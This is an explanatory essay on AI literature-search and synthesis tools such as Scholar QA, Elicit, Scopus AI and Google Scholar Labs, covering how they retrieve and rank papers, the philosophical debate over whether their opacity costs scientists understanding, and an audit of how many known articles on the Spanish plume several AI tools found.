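# AI literature tools as black boxes: do scientists lose understanding of their own evidence?

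## How AI literature tools work and where their workings are hidden

AI literature tools are programs that use machine learning to find, rank, summarise or combine research papers. A researcher types a question in ordinary language and gets back a list of papers, a written answer with citations, or both. The large subscription databases have added such tools, start-ups sell them, and Google and the nonprofit Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) run free ones. Many scientists now go through these tools to reach their evidence base, the published studies that support their claims.

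Suppose a pharmacologist asks Scholar QA, a free tool from Ai2, whether a certain drug impairs memory. Singh, Chang and colleagues reported in *Ai2 Scholar QA* (2025) that the tool took two and a half minutes on average to answer a question and wrote about 2,400 words. The prose is fluent, and she can click on the citations to see the papers behind it. She will have more trouble finding out why the tool chose these papers, which others came close, and whether one of those would have changed the answer. A black box is a system whose outputs users can see but whose reasons for those outputs they cannot inspect or follow.

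Complaints that AI literature tools are black boxes predate ChatGPT, which OpenAI released in November 2022. *Are we being served?* (Titz, 2017), published that June in *Horizons*, the magazine of the Swiss National Science Foundation, looked at AI assistants for scientists. One was Horizon Scanning, which a Toronto start-up called Meta (not the present owner of Facebook) advertised as able to trace a scientific concept back to its origin. Two outside experts, Jana Koehler of the University of Lucerne and Peter Flach of the University of Bristol, could not give a firm opinion of it because they lacked concrete information. Titz wrote that it was just like a black box to them. A rival product, Iris, had a free version on its website, so Titz could report that some of its hits were useless because it linked unrelated concepts.

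Commercial secrecy was the obstacle for Koehler and Flach, and a decent technical paper would have helped them. But publication does little to help when the calculation is too large for any reader to follow, which can happen even if a company documents its software fully. Sometimes the software ran a search and discarded most of what it found, and either nobody kept a record or nobody gave it to the user. If no record was kept, publishing how the software works will not recover it.

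### Searches that anyone can repeat

A conventional database search matches words. A researcher studying what motivates distance students might enter the Boolean query (students OR learners) AND motivation AND ("distance learning" OR "online learning"). The database returns only the records that satisfy this expression. If a paper she knows is missing, she can check each part of the query to find the one that excluded it. If the paper uses the term "e-learning", for example, she can add that term and search again. A colleague who enters the same query gets the same records, as long as nobody has updated the database in between.

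Systematic reviews, in which researchers search for, select and assess studies by a method they fix in advance, depend on this property. Stockholm University Library (2026), in *AI-assisted Literature Search*, still considers traditional databases the most reliable option for anyone who must not miss a relevant study. Boolean searches can also hide studies, since a searcher who never thinks of "e-learning" gets no warning that papers using that term are missing. But the rule that excluded them is visible, so anyone can criticise it.

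Some AI tools keep most of this. In Web of Science Research Assistant, a large language model (a text-generating program like the one behind ChatGPT) turns the user's question into a Boolean expression, which the tool displays. Aaron Tay, a librarian at Singapore Management University, found that the tool's top eight results matched those of the displayed expression, in the same order. In *The reproducibility and interpretability of academic Ai search engines*, he reports that the same question produced a different expression about one time in five. These informal tests suggest that users can check the tool's searches, even if they cannot tell why the model picked one synonym over another.

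Primo Research Assistant, an add-on to a common library catalogue, also displays its Boolean expression, but then reorders the first 30 results by how closely their meaning matches the query. Users can explain why a paper is in the list but not why it has a particular rank.

### From the question to the ranked list

Most newer tools compare texts by meaning from the start. Scholar QA is a good example because Ai2 has described its steps in unusual detail.

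AI literature tools start with a collection of papers to search. Scholar QA searched more than 100 million abstracts and the full text of 11.7 million papers, which Ai2 had split into 285.6 million short passages. For most papers, the software therefore had only the abstract and could miss a finding that appeared only in a table. Keenious, a Norwegian search service that matches only titles and abstracts, warns users that it will not match a topic that appears only in the body of a paper. When a maker doesn't describe its collection, the cause is secrecy or neglect, and a page of documentation would fix the problem.

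The next step is retrieval, in which a tool selects and ranks documents for a query. A language model rewrites the question in two versions, one for keyword search and one for search by meaning. Search by meaning uses embeddings, which are lists of numbers, or vectors, that represent the meaning of texts, so that similar texts lie close together. The software turns the query into a vector and looks for passages whose vectors point in nearly the same direction. It usually measures this with cosine similarity, which for vectors of length one is the sum of the products of their corresponding numbers.

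In this invented example, each text has two numbers instead of the usual hundreds. The first measures how much the text deals with a drug's harms, and the second how much it deals with the benefits. The query is at (0.6, 0.8), so it deals more with benefits than with harms. The collection holds three papers.

| Paper | Vector | Calculation | Cosine similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | (0.8, 0.6) | 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.6 | 0.96 |
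| B | (1, 0) | 0.6 × 1 + 0.8 × 0 | 0.60 |
| C | (0, 1) | 0.6 × 0 + 0.8 × 1 | 0.80 |

If the tool keeps the two highest-scoring papers, the user sees A and C and gets no notice that the tool dropped B, the paper wholly about harms. If the language model merely rephrases the question so that its vector becomes (0.8, 0.6), the scores change to 1.00 for A, 0.80 for B and 0.60 for C, and the tool drops C instead.

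With two labelled numbers, anyone can see how two texts were compared, but real embeddings have hundreds or thousands of numbers, none of them labelled. A reader can tell from a score of 0.60 that two texts lie some distance apart, but not in what respect they differ. This opacity comes from complexity, so publishing every number would not remove it. Practical shortcuts add to the problem. Ai2 compresses each number in its index to save storage. Search software also commonly uses approximate methods that quickly find most of the nearest vectors without comparing the query with every vector in a huge collection. Tay names these methods as a major reason why the same query can return slightly different papers at different times.

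Many tools combine the comparison of meaning with a keyword score, usually from a formula called BM25, which rewards texts that contain the query's words and gives rare words more weight. Scholar QA gives meaning a weight of 0.6 and keywords 0.4. If the keyword scores for the first query in the example, on a scale from 0 to 1, are 0.5 for A, 1 for B and 0 for C, the totals come to about 0.78, 0.76 and 0.48. B replaces C because of a design decision that few users will ever hear of.

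Ai2 published the weights and explained where they came from. The team tuned its retrieval on 500 machine-written queries, for which GPT-4-turbo, an OpenAI model, had labelled passages as relevant or not. On a sample of 100 queries, the model's labels agreed with those of human annotators 80% of the time. So even in a tool with open code, "relevant" partly means what another company's language model labelled relevant, and no formula can state that criterion explicitly.

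A Boolean search returns only the records that match the query. In an embedding search, every record matches to some degree, so there is "no natural point where results stop", as Keenious says, and someone has to choose a cutoff. Scholar QA fetches up to 256 passages and 20 abstracts and passes them to a reranker, a neural network that processes the query and a passage together and produces a single score for the pair. It keeps the 50 with the highest scores. Ai2's separate search tool, Paper Finder, uses a language model for this step. The model splits the request into several criteria, grades each candidate on every one, and combines the grades (Ai2, 2025).

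Such grades look more like reasons than a bare number does, but they may not accurately reflect what produced the ranking. Checking whether they do requires methods for explaining rankings. The user sees the papers above the cutoff but rarely gets a list of those just below it, even though the software had one.

### From the ranked list to the written answer

In retrieval-augmented generation, a language model writes its answer from documents fetched for the query, and ideally from nothing else. The resulting synthesis combines the findings of several papers into one account. This approach lowers the risk of invented references and gives readers sources to check.

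After Scholar QA ranks the papers, a language model goes through those that pass one at a time and copies out the quotations relevant to the question. If it finds a paper's material irrelevant, the paper is dropped at this stage. The model then drafts an outline of the answer without referring to the quotations. Next, the software sorts the quotations under the outline's headings, and the model writes the sections one by one. A theme that is prominent in the papers but absent from the outline therefore has no obvious place in the answer.

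Some headings have no quotations, so the model writes those sections from what it learned in training, and the tool labels the text "LLM Memory". Singh and colleagues first built a stricter version that wrote only from the quotations, but loosened it because the system failed to answer the question when the retrieved passages were poor. The label is a good idea because it lets readers see that a statement has no retrieved source. They still can't find out what in the training data the statement came from, since nobody has a record of that.

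The final answer can also cite papers that the search never found. When a quotation mentions another study, the software may fetch that study's abstract and cite it. This often helps the reader by bringing in the original work behind a later paper, but it also means that the ranking alone no longer explains the reference list.

Deep research tools repeat the whole cycle, planning and running many searches before writing a report with citations. They are AI agents, programs in which a language model chooses and carries out a series of steps. Paper Finder doesn't write such a report, but Ai2's account of it shows how the repeated searching works. A language model words the request in several ways. The software searches three embedding indexes with each version and also runs a keyword search. It adds papers that many of the retrieved passages cite, and a model grades the candidates. The software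 then uses the best candidates to write new queries, and looks up the papers they cite and the papers that cite them. It repeats this for several rounds, until it has enough good papers or has scanned too many candidates.

Grading papers takes time and money, so Paper Finder learns during a search which sources are yielding good papers and draws more candidates from those. This is sensible, but it can leave a relevant paper ungraded because the source leading to it had yielded few good papers so far. By default, the tool also runs in a fast mode that skips the extra rounds. Users can watch the steps on screen, but to work out later why a paper is missing, they would need every query, candidate and grade from that run, and published code does not contain them.

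### Two things a researcher can lose

A researcher may not know how a tool selected her set of papers, including what it searched, what cutoff it used, and which papers fell below it. Or she may not know what the papers say, because she has read only a summary of them. People often call both problems a "black box" without distinguishing them, but either can occur without the other.

The pharmacologist could read papers A and C in full and still not know that B exists. A colleague might build an exemplary Boolean search, save it, and then read only a machine-written digest of the forty trials it found. He could defend how he selected the trials, but he could not say whether the largest one had a proper control group.

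In August 2026, Google introduced a feature that isolates the second of these situations almost perfectly. Google Scholar's *Quick Read* (2026) gives the user a short presentation of a single paper, written around her query, with sections for answers, approach and considerations. The links appear only for papers she can already open. The feature has little effect on which papers she finds, but she may miss anything in the paper that her question did not ask about.

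These two kinds of hidden workings need different remedies. Publishing the ranking formula would help the pharmacologist learn why the tool left out paper B, but not what paper A says. If the tool linked each sentence to the exact passage it was based on, she could check its account of paper A, though paper B would still be hidden from her.

### The tools in use in late 2026

The makers' own documents on current products vary a great deal. Elicit, a company that claims more than five million researchers as users, publishes a description of its search method for people to cite. Elsevier's *Scopus AI-Enabled Features* (2026) covers the AI functions of Scopus, its database of abstracts and citations. SMU Libraries, at Singapore Management University, offers a usable outline of how Consensus, a search engine for research papers, works. Google has said so little about Scholar Labs, its AI search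 mode, that the best account of where the tool stops is Tay's *Scholar Labs Early Review*, which is based on a day of outside testing.

| Tool | What it searches | How it orders papers | Where it stops | Account from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asta (literature summaries) | Over 100 million abstracts, 11.7 million full texts (2025) | Published weights and code | 50 passages | Singh and colleagues |
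| Elicit | 138 million papers | Embeddings, then a relevance model | 500 papers | Elicit |
| Consensus | Research papers | Keywords and meaning, then match and strength of research | 1,500 results reranked; 10, 20 or 50 papers summarised | SMU Libraries |
| Scopus AI | Abstracts since 2003 | Cosine similarity, then relevance, recency and citations | 20 papers, or 40 for longer reports | Elsevier |
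| Google Scholar Labs | Google Scholar | General description only | Apparently 50 relevant papers or 300 evaluated (2025) | Tay |

Makers of AI literature tools disclose the most about what their tools search. Elicit says its three sources are Semantic Scholar (Ai2's index), PubMed (a medical database) and OpenAlex (an open catalogue of research). It also says that it works from the title and abstract when it lacks the full text, and that it leaves out books and dissertations, so a historian can tell that it isn't the place to look for monographs.

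In its posts about Scholar Labs, Google gives neither the size nor the contents of the index. Tay believes that it is much larger than the open catalogues and includes full text from almost every major publisher. A Google spokesperson told infoDOCKET (2025), a library news site, that the explanations draw on full text where available. If Tay is right, outsiders know least about the tool that covers the most literature.

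The tools disclose less about how they rank papers. Elicit lists its stages in order but does not name the models it uses. Its suggested methods text gives a cut-off of 500 papers, while its home page in autumn 2026 advertised up to 1,000. The two figures may belong to different functions, but an author who pastes the text into a paper cannot be sure it describes the search she ran. Consensus's semantic search uses a proprietary model from another company, according to Elastic's *Consensus upgrades academic research platform with advanced semantic search and AI tools*, so a supplier keeps some of its workings hidden.

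He, Peng and colleagues (2026) go further in *MedViz*, saying that Elicit and a similar tool, Scite, answer from a small subset of papers without showing how they selected it. Their paper presents a rival tool, in which users pick the papers themselves from a visual map. The criticism is too strong as a general description of Elicit's method, but it seems about right for any single search, since a list of stages does not explain why one paper ranked 500th and another 501st.

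Elsevier is the most revealing case because it offers both kinds of search on the same database. Its AI Query Builder turns a question into a Boolean expression that the user can edit, save and rerun with reproducible results. Scopus AI compares vectors, then uses a language model with written instructions to prioritize sources by relevance, recency and citation count. Elsevier does not say how much weight each factor gets. Since at least 2024 the tool has also used RAG Fusion, an Elsevier executive told The Scholarly Kitchen (2024), a blog on academic publishing. In this variant, a language model expands the user's query to bring in other perspectives.

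When Tay repeatedly asked Scopus AI the same question, the Boolean part of its search changed about half the time, and the final list was even less stable. Users also can't count on Elsevier having a record of the search, because the company says it keeps chat history only to improve the product, in compliance with the rules. Using AI does not in itself cause these problems, since the Query Builder also uses AI.

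Google discloses little about how Scholar Labs searches. According to Google (2025), the tool identifies the key topics and relationships in a question and searches for all of them, so a question about caffeine and short-term memory might also lead to studies of cognition at particular ages. In one of Tay's tests, the interface indicated 11 separate queries but did not show what they were. Tay called Google's explanation "so generic as to be almost useless", and the company's note on Google Scholar's updated version in 2026 is no more specific. The stopping points in the table date from the launch and may have changed since. Scholar Labs describes each paper separately, while most of its competitors combine papers into one answer, so its users have less ready-made synthesis to rely on.

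Google has a history of such reticence. *Google Scholar – Platforming the scholarly economy* describes Scholar's tools as "user-friendly but opaque" and argues that they weaken the academy's ability to understand how it evaluates itself.

Asta is the most open of the five. Ai2 launched it on 25 August 2025 and folded Paper Finder and Scholar QA into it, and its agents are open source, according to *Unraveling the Ai2 Asta Scholarly Research Assistant Citation System* (2026). But the public code for Paper Finder is a frozen snapshot, because Ai2 has not released the full live system. In 2025, Scholar QA wrote its answers with Claude 3.7, a closed model from Anthropic, so outsiders can study the surrounding code closely but cannot see how the model produced the text.

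General assistants such as ChatGPT and Gemini also have deep research modes, which scientists use to search the literature. Tay noted in late 2025 that Google's and OpenAI's modes both relied mainly on the open web. Stockholm University Library notes that chatbots in general have no academic index of their own and may answer from training data without searching. These modes have no fixed collection whose contents a user could check.

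General agents and specialised tools are becoming less distinct. On 1 December 2026 Google added a Dataset Curator and a Citation Checker to its general agent, which Mazumdar, Willmore and colleagues (2026) presented in *Google Antigravity*. Since July, Elicit has let other companies' agents call its search directly. An agent may now send a question to Elicit, which searches an index that Ai2 compiled, and give the researcher a report on the results. To find out what happened to paper B, she would need records from the agent, Elicit and Ai2.

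## Arguments on whether hidden workings cost scientists understanding

Philosophers were debating calculations that nobody can follow before scientists began using them to search the literature. Paul Humphreys, writing about computer simulations, called a process epistemically opaque to a person at a given time if she does not then know all the steps that matter to its result. He called it essentially opaque if no human being could know them all. Opacity in this sense is relative to a person. An engineer at Ai2 with the logs of a Scholar QA search may know why a particular paper fell below the cutoff, while the pharmacologist who asked the question does not.

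In *Grounds for trust*, Durán and Formanek (2018) split this knowledge into two requirements. A person must have access to the steps and be able to survey them, which means checking them all within human limits of time and attention. Trade secrets and missing logs prevent access, and an embedding calculation is too large for a person to survey.

From here it is a short step to a sceptical argument, which Durán and Formanek set out for simulations in order to reject it. For a literature search it would go like this:

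1. A researcher is justified in believing a result only if she can check the steps that produced it.
2. No human being can check all the steps of an embedding search.
3. So no researcher is justified in believing what an embedding search tells her.

The philosopher Julian Newman argued that software doesn't have to be opaque. In his view, opacity is a sign of bad engineering, because well-built programs consist of modules that let people find and correct errors. Durán and Formanek replied that good engineering also hides detail so that a programmer can use a module without looking inside it. Newman's argument applies even less to embeddings, whose unlabelled numbers don't divide into modules that a person could inspect one at a time.

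The weak point of the argument is the requirement to check every step. Mathematicians prove statements about all whole numbers without trying each one. A researcher who followed the requirement would also have to give up her statistics software. Even if the argument worked, its conclusion would be about whether her beliefs are justified, not how well she understands the papers.

### The case that AI tools create false understanding

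The anthropologist Lisa Messeri and the psychologist M. J. Crockett argued that AI can give scientists illusions of understanding. Their much-discussed *Nature* article, *Artificial intelligence and illusions of understanding in scientific research* (2024), sorted scientists' published hopes for AI into four "visions". AI as Surrogate produces data in place of sources such as human participants, AI as Quant analyses data, and AI as Arbiter judges papers and proposals. AI as Oracle, the vision behind AI literature tools, searches, evaluates and summarises the literature and suggests hypotheses.

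They don't number their premises, but the core of the argument is roughly this:

1. No scientist can read everything relevant, so all of them borrow knowledge from sources they trust.
2. AI tools attract trust, because their promoters describe them as tireless and unbiased, and because people like explanations that are simple and broad.
3. People who draw on a trusted source often mistake its knowledge for their own.
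4. So scientists who rely on AI tools will tend to believe that they understand more than they do.

Messeri and Crockett also see a risk to the scientific community as a whole. If AI makes some kinds of research easier, those kinds may crowd out the rest, and scientists who overrate their own understanding will be slow to notice. The article compares this to planting a single crop, which is efficient but can let one pest destroy the whole field. A literature search could produce each of the three illusions the article names.

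The *illusion of explanatory depth* is the belief that one understands something in more detail than one does. Messeri and Crockett give the example of a scientist who mistakes a model's 97% accuracy for an understanding of what the model predicts. The pharmacologist might finish reading Scholar QA's 2,400 words believing she could explain how the drug affects memory. If a colleague then asked why one trial found an effect and another did not, she might realise that she remembers the conclusion but not the doses or the memory tests.

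In the *illusion of exploratory breadth*, scientists think they are exploring every testable hypothesis when they are exploring only those that AI tools can test. The closest equivalent in a literature search is asking a tool for open questions. A tool that has only the abstracts of most papers will suggest questions based on those abstracts. If researchers recorded a side effect only in their tables, the tool won't suggest a question about it, and the scientist using the tool won't realize that one is missing.

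The *illusion of objectivity* is the belief that a tool has no standpoint or represents every standpoint. Some enthusiasts expect Oracles to cherry-pick the literature less than people do, but Scopus AI ranks papers partly by citation count, which favours work that other scientists have already noticed. Messeri and Crockett cite evidence that scholars from minority groups tend to produce more innovative work but that their colleagues take it up less. Ranking by citations would place that work lower in a list that looks neutral.

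Messeri and Crockett think the risks of AI may be low for routine tasks and for work a researcher could have done herself, and they do not say that scientists should avoid it. Their strongest claim is that more sophisticated models will not remove the illusions, and that more human-like ones may make them worse. They differ from critics who worry mainly about invented references, which better engineering can reduce.

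### The experiments behind the argument

The premise that people mistake a source's knowledge for their own is empirical and goes back to work by Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil in 2002. *Understanding, fast and shallow* describes their procedure. Participants learned to use a seven-point scale, with examples of shallow, partial and deep understanding. They rated how well they understood the workings of 48 items, such as a zipper and a can opener. Then they wrote step-by-step causal explanations of four of them, answered a question that required knowing the mechanism, read an expert's explanation, and rated themselves again.

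Their ratings dropped. Ylikoski (2009), in *The Illusion of Depth of Understanding in Science*, adds that the drop was strong across several studies and that participants were often shocked by their own ignorance. People judged their knowledge of facts, procedures and stories much more accurately, so general overconfidence can't be the whole explanation. Keil suggested several causes. People may mistake what they can read off the object in front of them for knowledge of their own. Knowing what a part is for can feel like knowing how it works. It is also hard to tell when an explanation is complete, and people seldom have to give one, so they rarely find out that they can't. A fluent synthesis open on the screen seems well suited to triggering all of these.

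Part of the drop in self-rated understanding may come from how people interpret the question. *Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing* points out that "How does this work?" often means "How do I use it?" Someone who rates her understanding of zippers highly may be correctly reporting that she can operate one. Likewise, a scientist who says she understands a literature may mean that she can find her way around it.

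In 2015, Matthew Fisher, Mariel Goddu and Keil ran nine experiments on how searching the internet affects people's estimates of their own understanding. Half of the participants looked up answers to questions such as why the moon has phases, while the other half received the same answers without searching. Everyone then estimated how well they could explain unrelated topics without outside help. The searchers rated themselves higher, even when their searches had turned up nothing useful. Fisher concluded that people count information they can look up as their own knowledge.

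Eliseev and Marsh (2023), in *Understanding why searching the internet inflates confidence in explanatory ability*, found the effect again across four experiments. Bittner and Storm (2021), in the conference poster *Online Search Begets Online Search*, found no conclusive evidence of a change in people's judgments of their own knowledge. The positive results carry more weight, but I would not assume that every search produces the effect.

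These experiments are limited evidence about hidden workings because they measured confidence rather than understanding. The 2015 searchers and non-searchers had the same information, and the result does not show that the searchers understood less of it. People can also overrate their knowledge and still have learned a good deal.

The other gap is that neither design varied how much people could see of the software's workings. Messeri and Crockett also cite an experiment in which participants rated their own understanding of a phenomenon higher after merely hearing that scientists understood it well. That experiment involved no opaque tool, so the illusion seems to come from having access to a knowledgeable source, and a perfectly documented search engine would probably cause it too. Hidden workings may matter more for correcting the illusion, because a searcher who can see her Boolean query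 can notice that she forgot a synonym, which she can't do from a ranked list alone.

Ylikoski thought that scientists are also prone to the illusion of understanding, and he offered three reasons as hypotheses. Scientists have the same minds as everyone else, journals have detailed rules for presenting data and methods but none for presenting explanations, and researchers at the frontier have no expert answer to compare with their own. *Understanding, fast and shallow* cites studies that found the illusion in experts as well as novices, though Messeri and Crockett list whether expertise protects people within their own field as an open question.

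### Relying on what one cannot check

John Hardwig had an answer to much of this in *Epistemic Dependence* (1985). If someone has good reasons to think that an expert has good reasons for a claim, he argued, then she has good reasons to believe it, even if she could never assess the expert's evidence herself. Applied to AI literature tools, his position gives an argument that runs against the sceptical one:

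1. Scientists constantly rely on testimony that they cannot check.
2. This reliance is often justified, since otherwise hardly any modern research would be.
3. So a researcher's inability to check a source does not, by itself, make it wrong for her to rely on it.

Messeri and Crockett accept that scientists depend on one another, and cite Hardwig on the point. Keil's experiments supply much of the case against AI tools, but his work also provides some of the best support for them. Keil (2010), in *The Feasibility of Folk Science*, suggests that scientists' grasp of mechanisms may be nearly as coarse and full of gaps as a layperson's. Science works anyway, because scientists learn to draw on what others understand. If gaps in individual scientists' understanding have never stopped science, critics need to show that the gaps AI leaves are worse.

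Hardwig was writing about people, who can have reasons for what they believe. Extending the defence to software requires an account of why a program would deserve trust, which Durán and Formanek offer. They start from Alvin Goldman's process reliabilism, which holds that a belief is justified if it comes from a process that tends to produce true beliefs. Goldman compared this to an espresso machine. Even if the drinker doesn't know how the machine works, a good cup from a reliable one makes a good cup tomorrow more likely, while a lucky cup from a bad one does not.

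Durán and Formanek call their version computational reliabilism, and it is stricter than Goldman's. A researcher need not see inside the program, but if she calls it reliable she must be able to say why. They name four sources of such reasons, which carry over to literature tools fairly well:

- **Verification and validation.** Programmers check that the software computes what they meant it to, and testers compare its results with the world. Testers of a literature tool could give it questions for which reviewers have already found the relevant papers.
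- **Robustness analysis.** If differently built models agree on a result, it is less likely to be an accident of one design. Several tools, or several wordings of a question, should return much the same papers. The shifting lists that Tay got from Scopus AI count against it here.
- **A history of successes and failures.** Methods with a good record tend to survive.
- **Expert knowledge.** Durán and Formanek consider this weak on its own, because experts have their quirks.

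*Beyond transparency* (Durán, 2025) extends the theory to machine learning, and its main example is a kind of literature tool. BenevolentAI combined biomedical databases with information from research papers, and a team used it to identify baricitinib, an arthritis drug, as a treatment for COVID-19. A believer in transparency would justify this result by tracing it through the system's knowledge graph, a map of relationships between drugs, genes and diseases. Durán would instead point to the record of the system's search algorithm and to the physicians and chemists who worked on the system.

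He argues that seeing how a model works is not enough to justify believing its output. In 2016 Xiaolin Wu and Xi Zhang trained a neural network to sort identity photographs into criminals and non-criminals, and reported an accuracy of about 95%. Even if they could show exactly which facial features produced each verdict, that would not justify believing that a particular man is a criminal, because nothing known about crime supports inferring it from a face.

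As Durán himself says, the example counts just as much against a reliabilist who looks only at the accuracy figure. He also warns that a system that is reliable in one setting may not be reliable in another. IBM's Watson for Oncology, which recommended cancer treatments, was successful in the United States, but its recommendations matched those of local doctors in South Korea and Denmark only a fraction of the time. Similarly, a literature tool that does well on drug trials may do badly on the history of medicine.

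### Accepting an answer and understanding it

I think the reliabilists are right about justification, and that opacity alone is no reason to reject an answer. But under their theory the user needs evidence that the tool is reliable, and she can't get it without some disclosure. Test results mean little if the maker changes the model without telling anyone, or if nobody knows which collection the tool searched.

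A tool's average reliability is also of limited use for judging a single answer. Suppose a tool gets 95% of its statements right and produces a synthesis of 20 statements. If the errors are independent, the chance that all 20 are right is 0.95 to the power of 20, or about 36%. The pharmacologist is justified in believing each statement, yet the synthesis probably contains a mistake, and she can't use the reliability figure to find it.

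Ylikoski treats understanding as an ability, above all the ability to say what would have happened if things had been different. A reliable tool may justify the pharmacologist in believing that the drug impairs memory. To understand the finding, she should also have some idea whether half the dose would do the same, or whether the patients' illness could account for the result. Durán defends the justification of beliefs and doesn't claim to explain how scientists gain this understanding. He passes over how BenevolentAI's graph could also help them gain it. The graph showed that some rival drugs blocked one of the relevant proteins but lacked baricitinib's other effects, and a researcher who followed this could answer questions about drugs the system had not recommended.

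None of this makes a loss of understanding inevitable. A good synthesis might give her a better explanation of the pattern of doses than she would have worked out alone, and she can learn from it without knowing anything about cosine similarity. Finding out how much people do learn from AI summaries requires experiments.

Hidden workings more directly limit her ability to answer a different what-if question. If a large trial had found no harm to memory, would she have seen it? She can work this out from the query in a Boolean search but not in an embedding search, though a measured recall, the share of relevant papers that the tool finds, gives her a probability. This makes up for part of the loss, provided that the missing papers are not all of one kind. Suppose the tool finds 95 of 100 relevant papers, and eight of the 100 report no harm. If all five missing papers are among those eight,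 she will see only three of the eight, even though the tool's recall is 95%.

A researcher could ask a colleague who had picked the papers whether he had looked for negative results and why he left out paper B, and he might admit that he doesn't know the psychiatric journals. But people also give tidy reasons for choices they made on instinct, and Ylikoski notes that scientists mostly judge specialists in other fields by reputation, because they are not competent to judge them in any other way. Software can now answer questions too, although its explanation for ranking a paper low may have little to do with the calculation. If a thousand researchers all use one tool, they may all miss the same paper, whereas a thousand colleagues would leave out different ones. Hardwig's argument does not cover that risk, and it is where Messeri and Crockett's worry about monocultures is strongest.

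### Replies from 2025 and 2026

Shiffrin, Stigler and Keil (2026) argue in *Illusions of Understanding in the Sciences* that scientists often overrate their understanding, with or without AI. They draw on the 2015 experiments and Messeri's work, and expect the illusion to grow as outside information becomes easier to get. They add that a user's belief in a source's authority can make a shallow explanation seem deep.

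Several critics think this argument confuses ordinary limits with mistakes. Heck (2026), in *Uncovering Illusions of Understanding*, says that scientific explanations are always incomplete and that scientists who treat them as provisional know this. He recommends tools such as preregistration, in which researchers record their predictions and methods in advance. The written protocol of a systematic review similarly sets out the search in advance. According to *Against the Pathologization of Scientific Understanding*, Shiffrin and colleagues mistake the limitations of individuals for failures of the whole system. *All illusions are wrong, but some are useful* accepts that scientists have illusions but considers them harmful only when scientists become complacent and stop trying to understand more.

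*Is the "theory-theory" of understanding a mistake?* offers the most radical reply. It denies that human understanding rests on theories stored in the head and proposes an interactive account instead. If this is right, the 2015 experiments may have tested the wrong thing by asking people what they could explain without outside help. A pharmacologist who is good at questioning her sources might understand her field well while remembering little of it. I find this persuasive for facts she can look up, but less so for noticing that something is missing, because she has to know enough to ask.

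Two other papers from 2026 discuss Messeri and Crockett. *When Does an Interpretation Count as Established?* (2026) argues that an institution can accept a polished text as a genuine achievement even when nobody involved is under any illusion. Conversely, a researcher's overconfidence does not prove a wider failure if she labels the AI's output as a lead and keeps the counterexamples with it. Making individuals less overconfident might therefore not reduce the collective problem.

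*The Spectral Dynamics and Noise Geometry of Muon* (2026), a paper on a method for training neural networks, was written by AI except for one section, in which the human authors describe their precautions. They checked the theorem statements, experimental logs and claims of novelty by hand, and told the AI system to weaken or remove claims that lacked full support. They also borrow the term "closure failure" for a manuscript that presents a question as settled before anyone has verified the answer. A literature synthesis could fail in the same way by summarizing six conflicting trials in a sentence that hides the conflict.

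### What each side predicts

Neither side has set out its predictions as a list, but the arguments commit them to different results.

| What to measure | If AI tools create illusions | If using them is ordinary dependence |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence compared with ability to explain | Users of AI summaries overrate themselves more than readers of a review by a human expert | Both groups overrate themselves about equally |
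| Effect of a more accurate tool | Overconfidence stays or grows | Users' conclusions improve, and their trust is better founded |
| Judgments of coverage | Users think a search complete when it missed a body of work | Users who know the tool's measured recall judge coverage about right |
| Topics across a field | Research narrows as use spreads | Research stays as varied as before |

Someone who reads any summary of the trials will probably know less about them than someone who read the trials themselves. A study therefore can't show whether AI contributes to this gap unless it also includes people who read a human expert's review.

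Testing the effect of hidden workings requires a different study design. Researchers would give all participants the same papers and written answer, and vary only how much of the search each participant can see. If hidden workings matter, participants who see the queries and the rejected papers should be better at judging what the search missed. Neither argument gives much reason to expect them to also be better at explaining what the papers say.

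## Audits of what the tools find, omit and say

An audit is the usual way to test how reliable an AI literature tool is. The auditor gives the tool a question that people have already answered and counts the differences between the answers. For a search, the auditor often compares the results with the list of papers in a published review, and for a written answer, with the text of the cited papers or the judgment of experts who know them.

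Besides recall, auditors measure a search's precision, the share of the papers it finds that are relevant. Suppose 100 relevant papers exist and a tool returns 50 papers, 40 of them relevant. Its recall is 40/100, or 40%, and its precision is 40/50, or 80%. The user can work out the precision by reading the 50 papers, but not the recall, because she doesn't know how many relevant papers the tool missed.

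Audits of this kind favour conventional searching because they give a tool no credit for finding a good paper that the original reviewers missed. They also measure the tool's mistakes rather than anyone's understanding. A scientist who notices and corrects a mistake loses only some time, so it matters a great deal which mistakes she can notice.

### A search for 102 known papers

The Spanish plume is a weather pattern associated with severe storms in western Europe. In 2025 the meteorologist David Schultz and two colleagues published a review of how scientists had used the term. They searched Google Scholar, Web of Science and the journals of two meteorological societies for the exact phrase, and collected 102 peer-reviewed articles from 1968 to 2023. They classed 18 as substantial, meaning that the article was about the plume or its argument depended on it. The other 84 mentioned it in passing.

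Al Kalbani, Schultz and colleagues (2026), in *Can Large Language Models Review the Scientific Literature?*, used that review as an answer key. They gave five AI tools the same prompt, asking for as many articles containing the phrase as possible. Three of the tools were the deep research modes of ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude. The other two were coding agents, OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code, which run on the user's computer and can operate a browser. All five could search the live web.

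| Tool | Articles found | Recall | Recall after library login |
|---|---|---|---|
| Codex | 42 | 41% | 80% |
| ChatGPT Deep Research | 40 | 39% | not tested |
| Gemini Deep Research | 16 | 16% | not tested |
| Claude Code | 15 | 15% | 77% |
| Claude (web) | 7 | 7% | not tested |
| All five together | 57 | 56% | not tested |

Every article the tools named was in the benchmark, so their precision was 100%. A user who checked the seven articles from Claude's web version would have found all seven relevant, but would not have learned that the tool had missed 95 others in the benchmark. Gemini's output put the number of articles that passed its screening at 35 but named only 16 of them. Even if the other 19 were all in the benchmark, Gemini's recall would have been 34%.

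Using several tools helped less than one might hope because their results overlapped. The five lists had 120 entries in total but only 57 different articles. The tools also missed substantial articles. Each found between 4 and 12 of the 18, and all five missed one of the four that were specifically about the plume.

### Paywalls and blocked programs

The tools missed some kinds of article far more than others. Together they found 78% of the articles from 2020 onward but only 48% of those from 1995 to 2019. They found 10 of the 11 articles in the American Meteorological Society's journals, which become free to read after a year. In *Weather*, a British journal that Wiley publishes, they found 13 of 35, and the other 22 make up almost half of the 45 articles that no tool found. Wiley's website offers the text of the journal's older issues only as scanned images, in which software cannot match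 a phrase.

To test the effect of access, Al Kalbani and colleagues ran the two coding agents twice with the same prompt, once without a library login and once after Al Kalbani had logged in to the University of Manchester's subscriptions. Codex's total rose from 42 articles to 82, and Claude Code's from 15 to 79. Most of the gain came from Wiley's journals, where Claude Code's total rose from 12 of 62 articles to 53.

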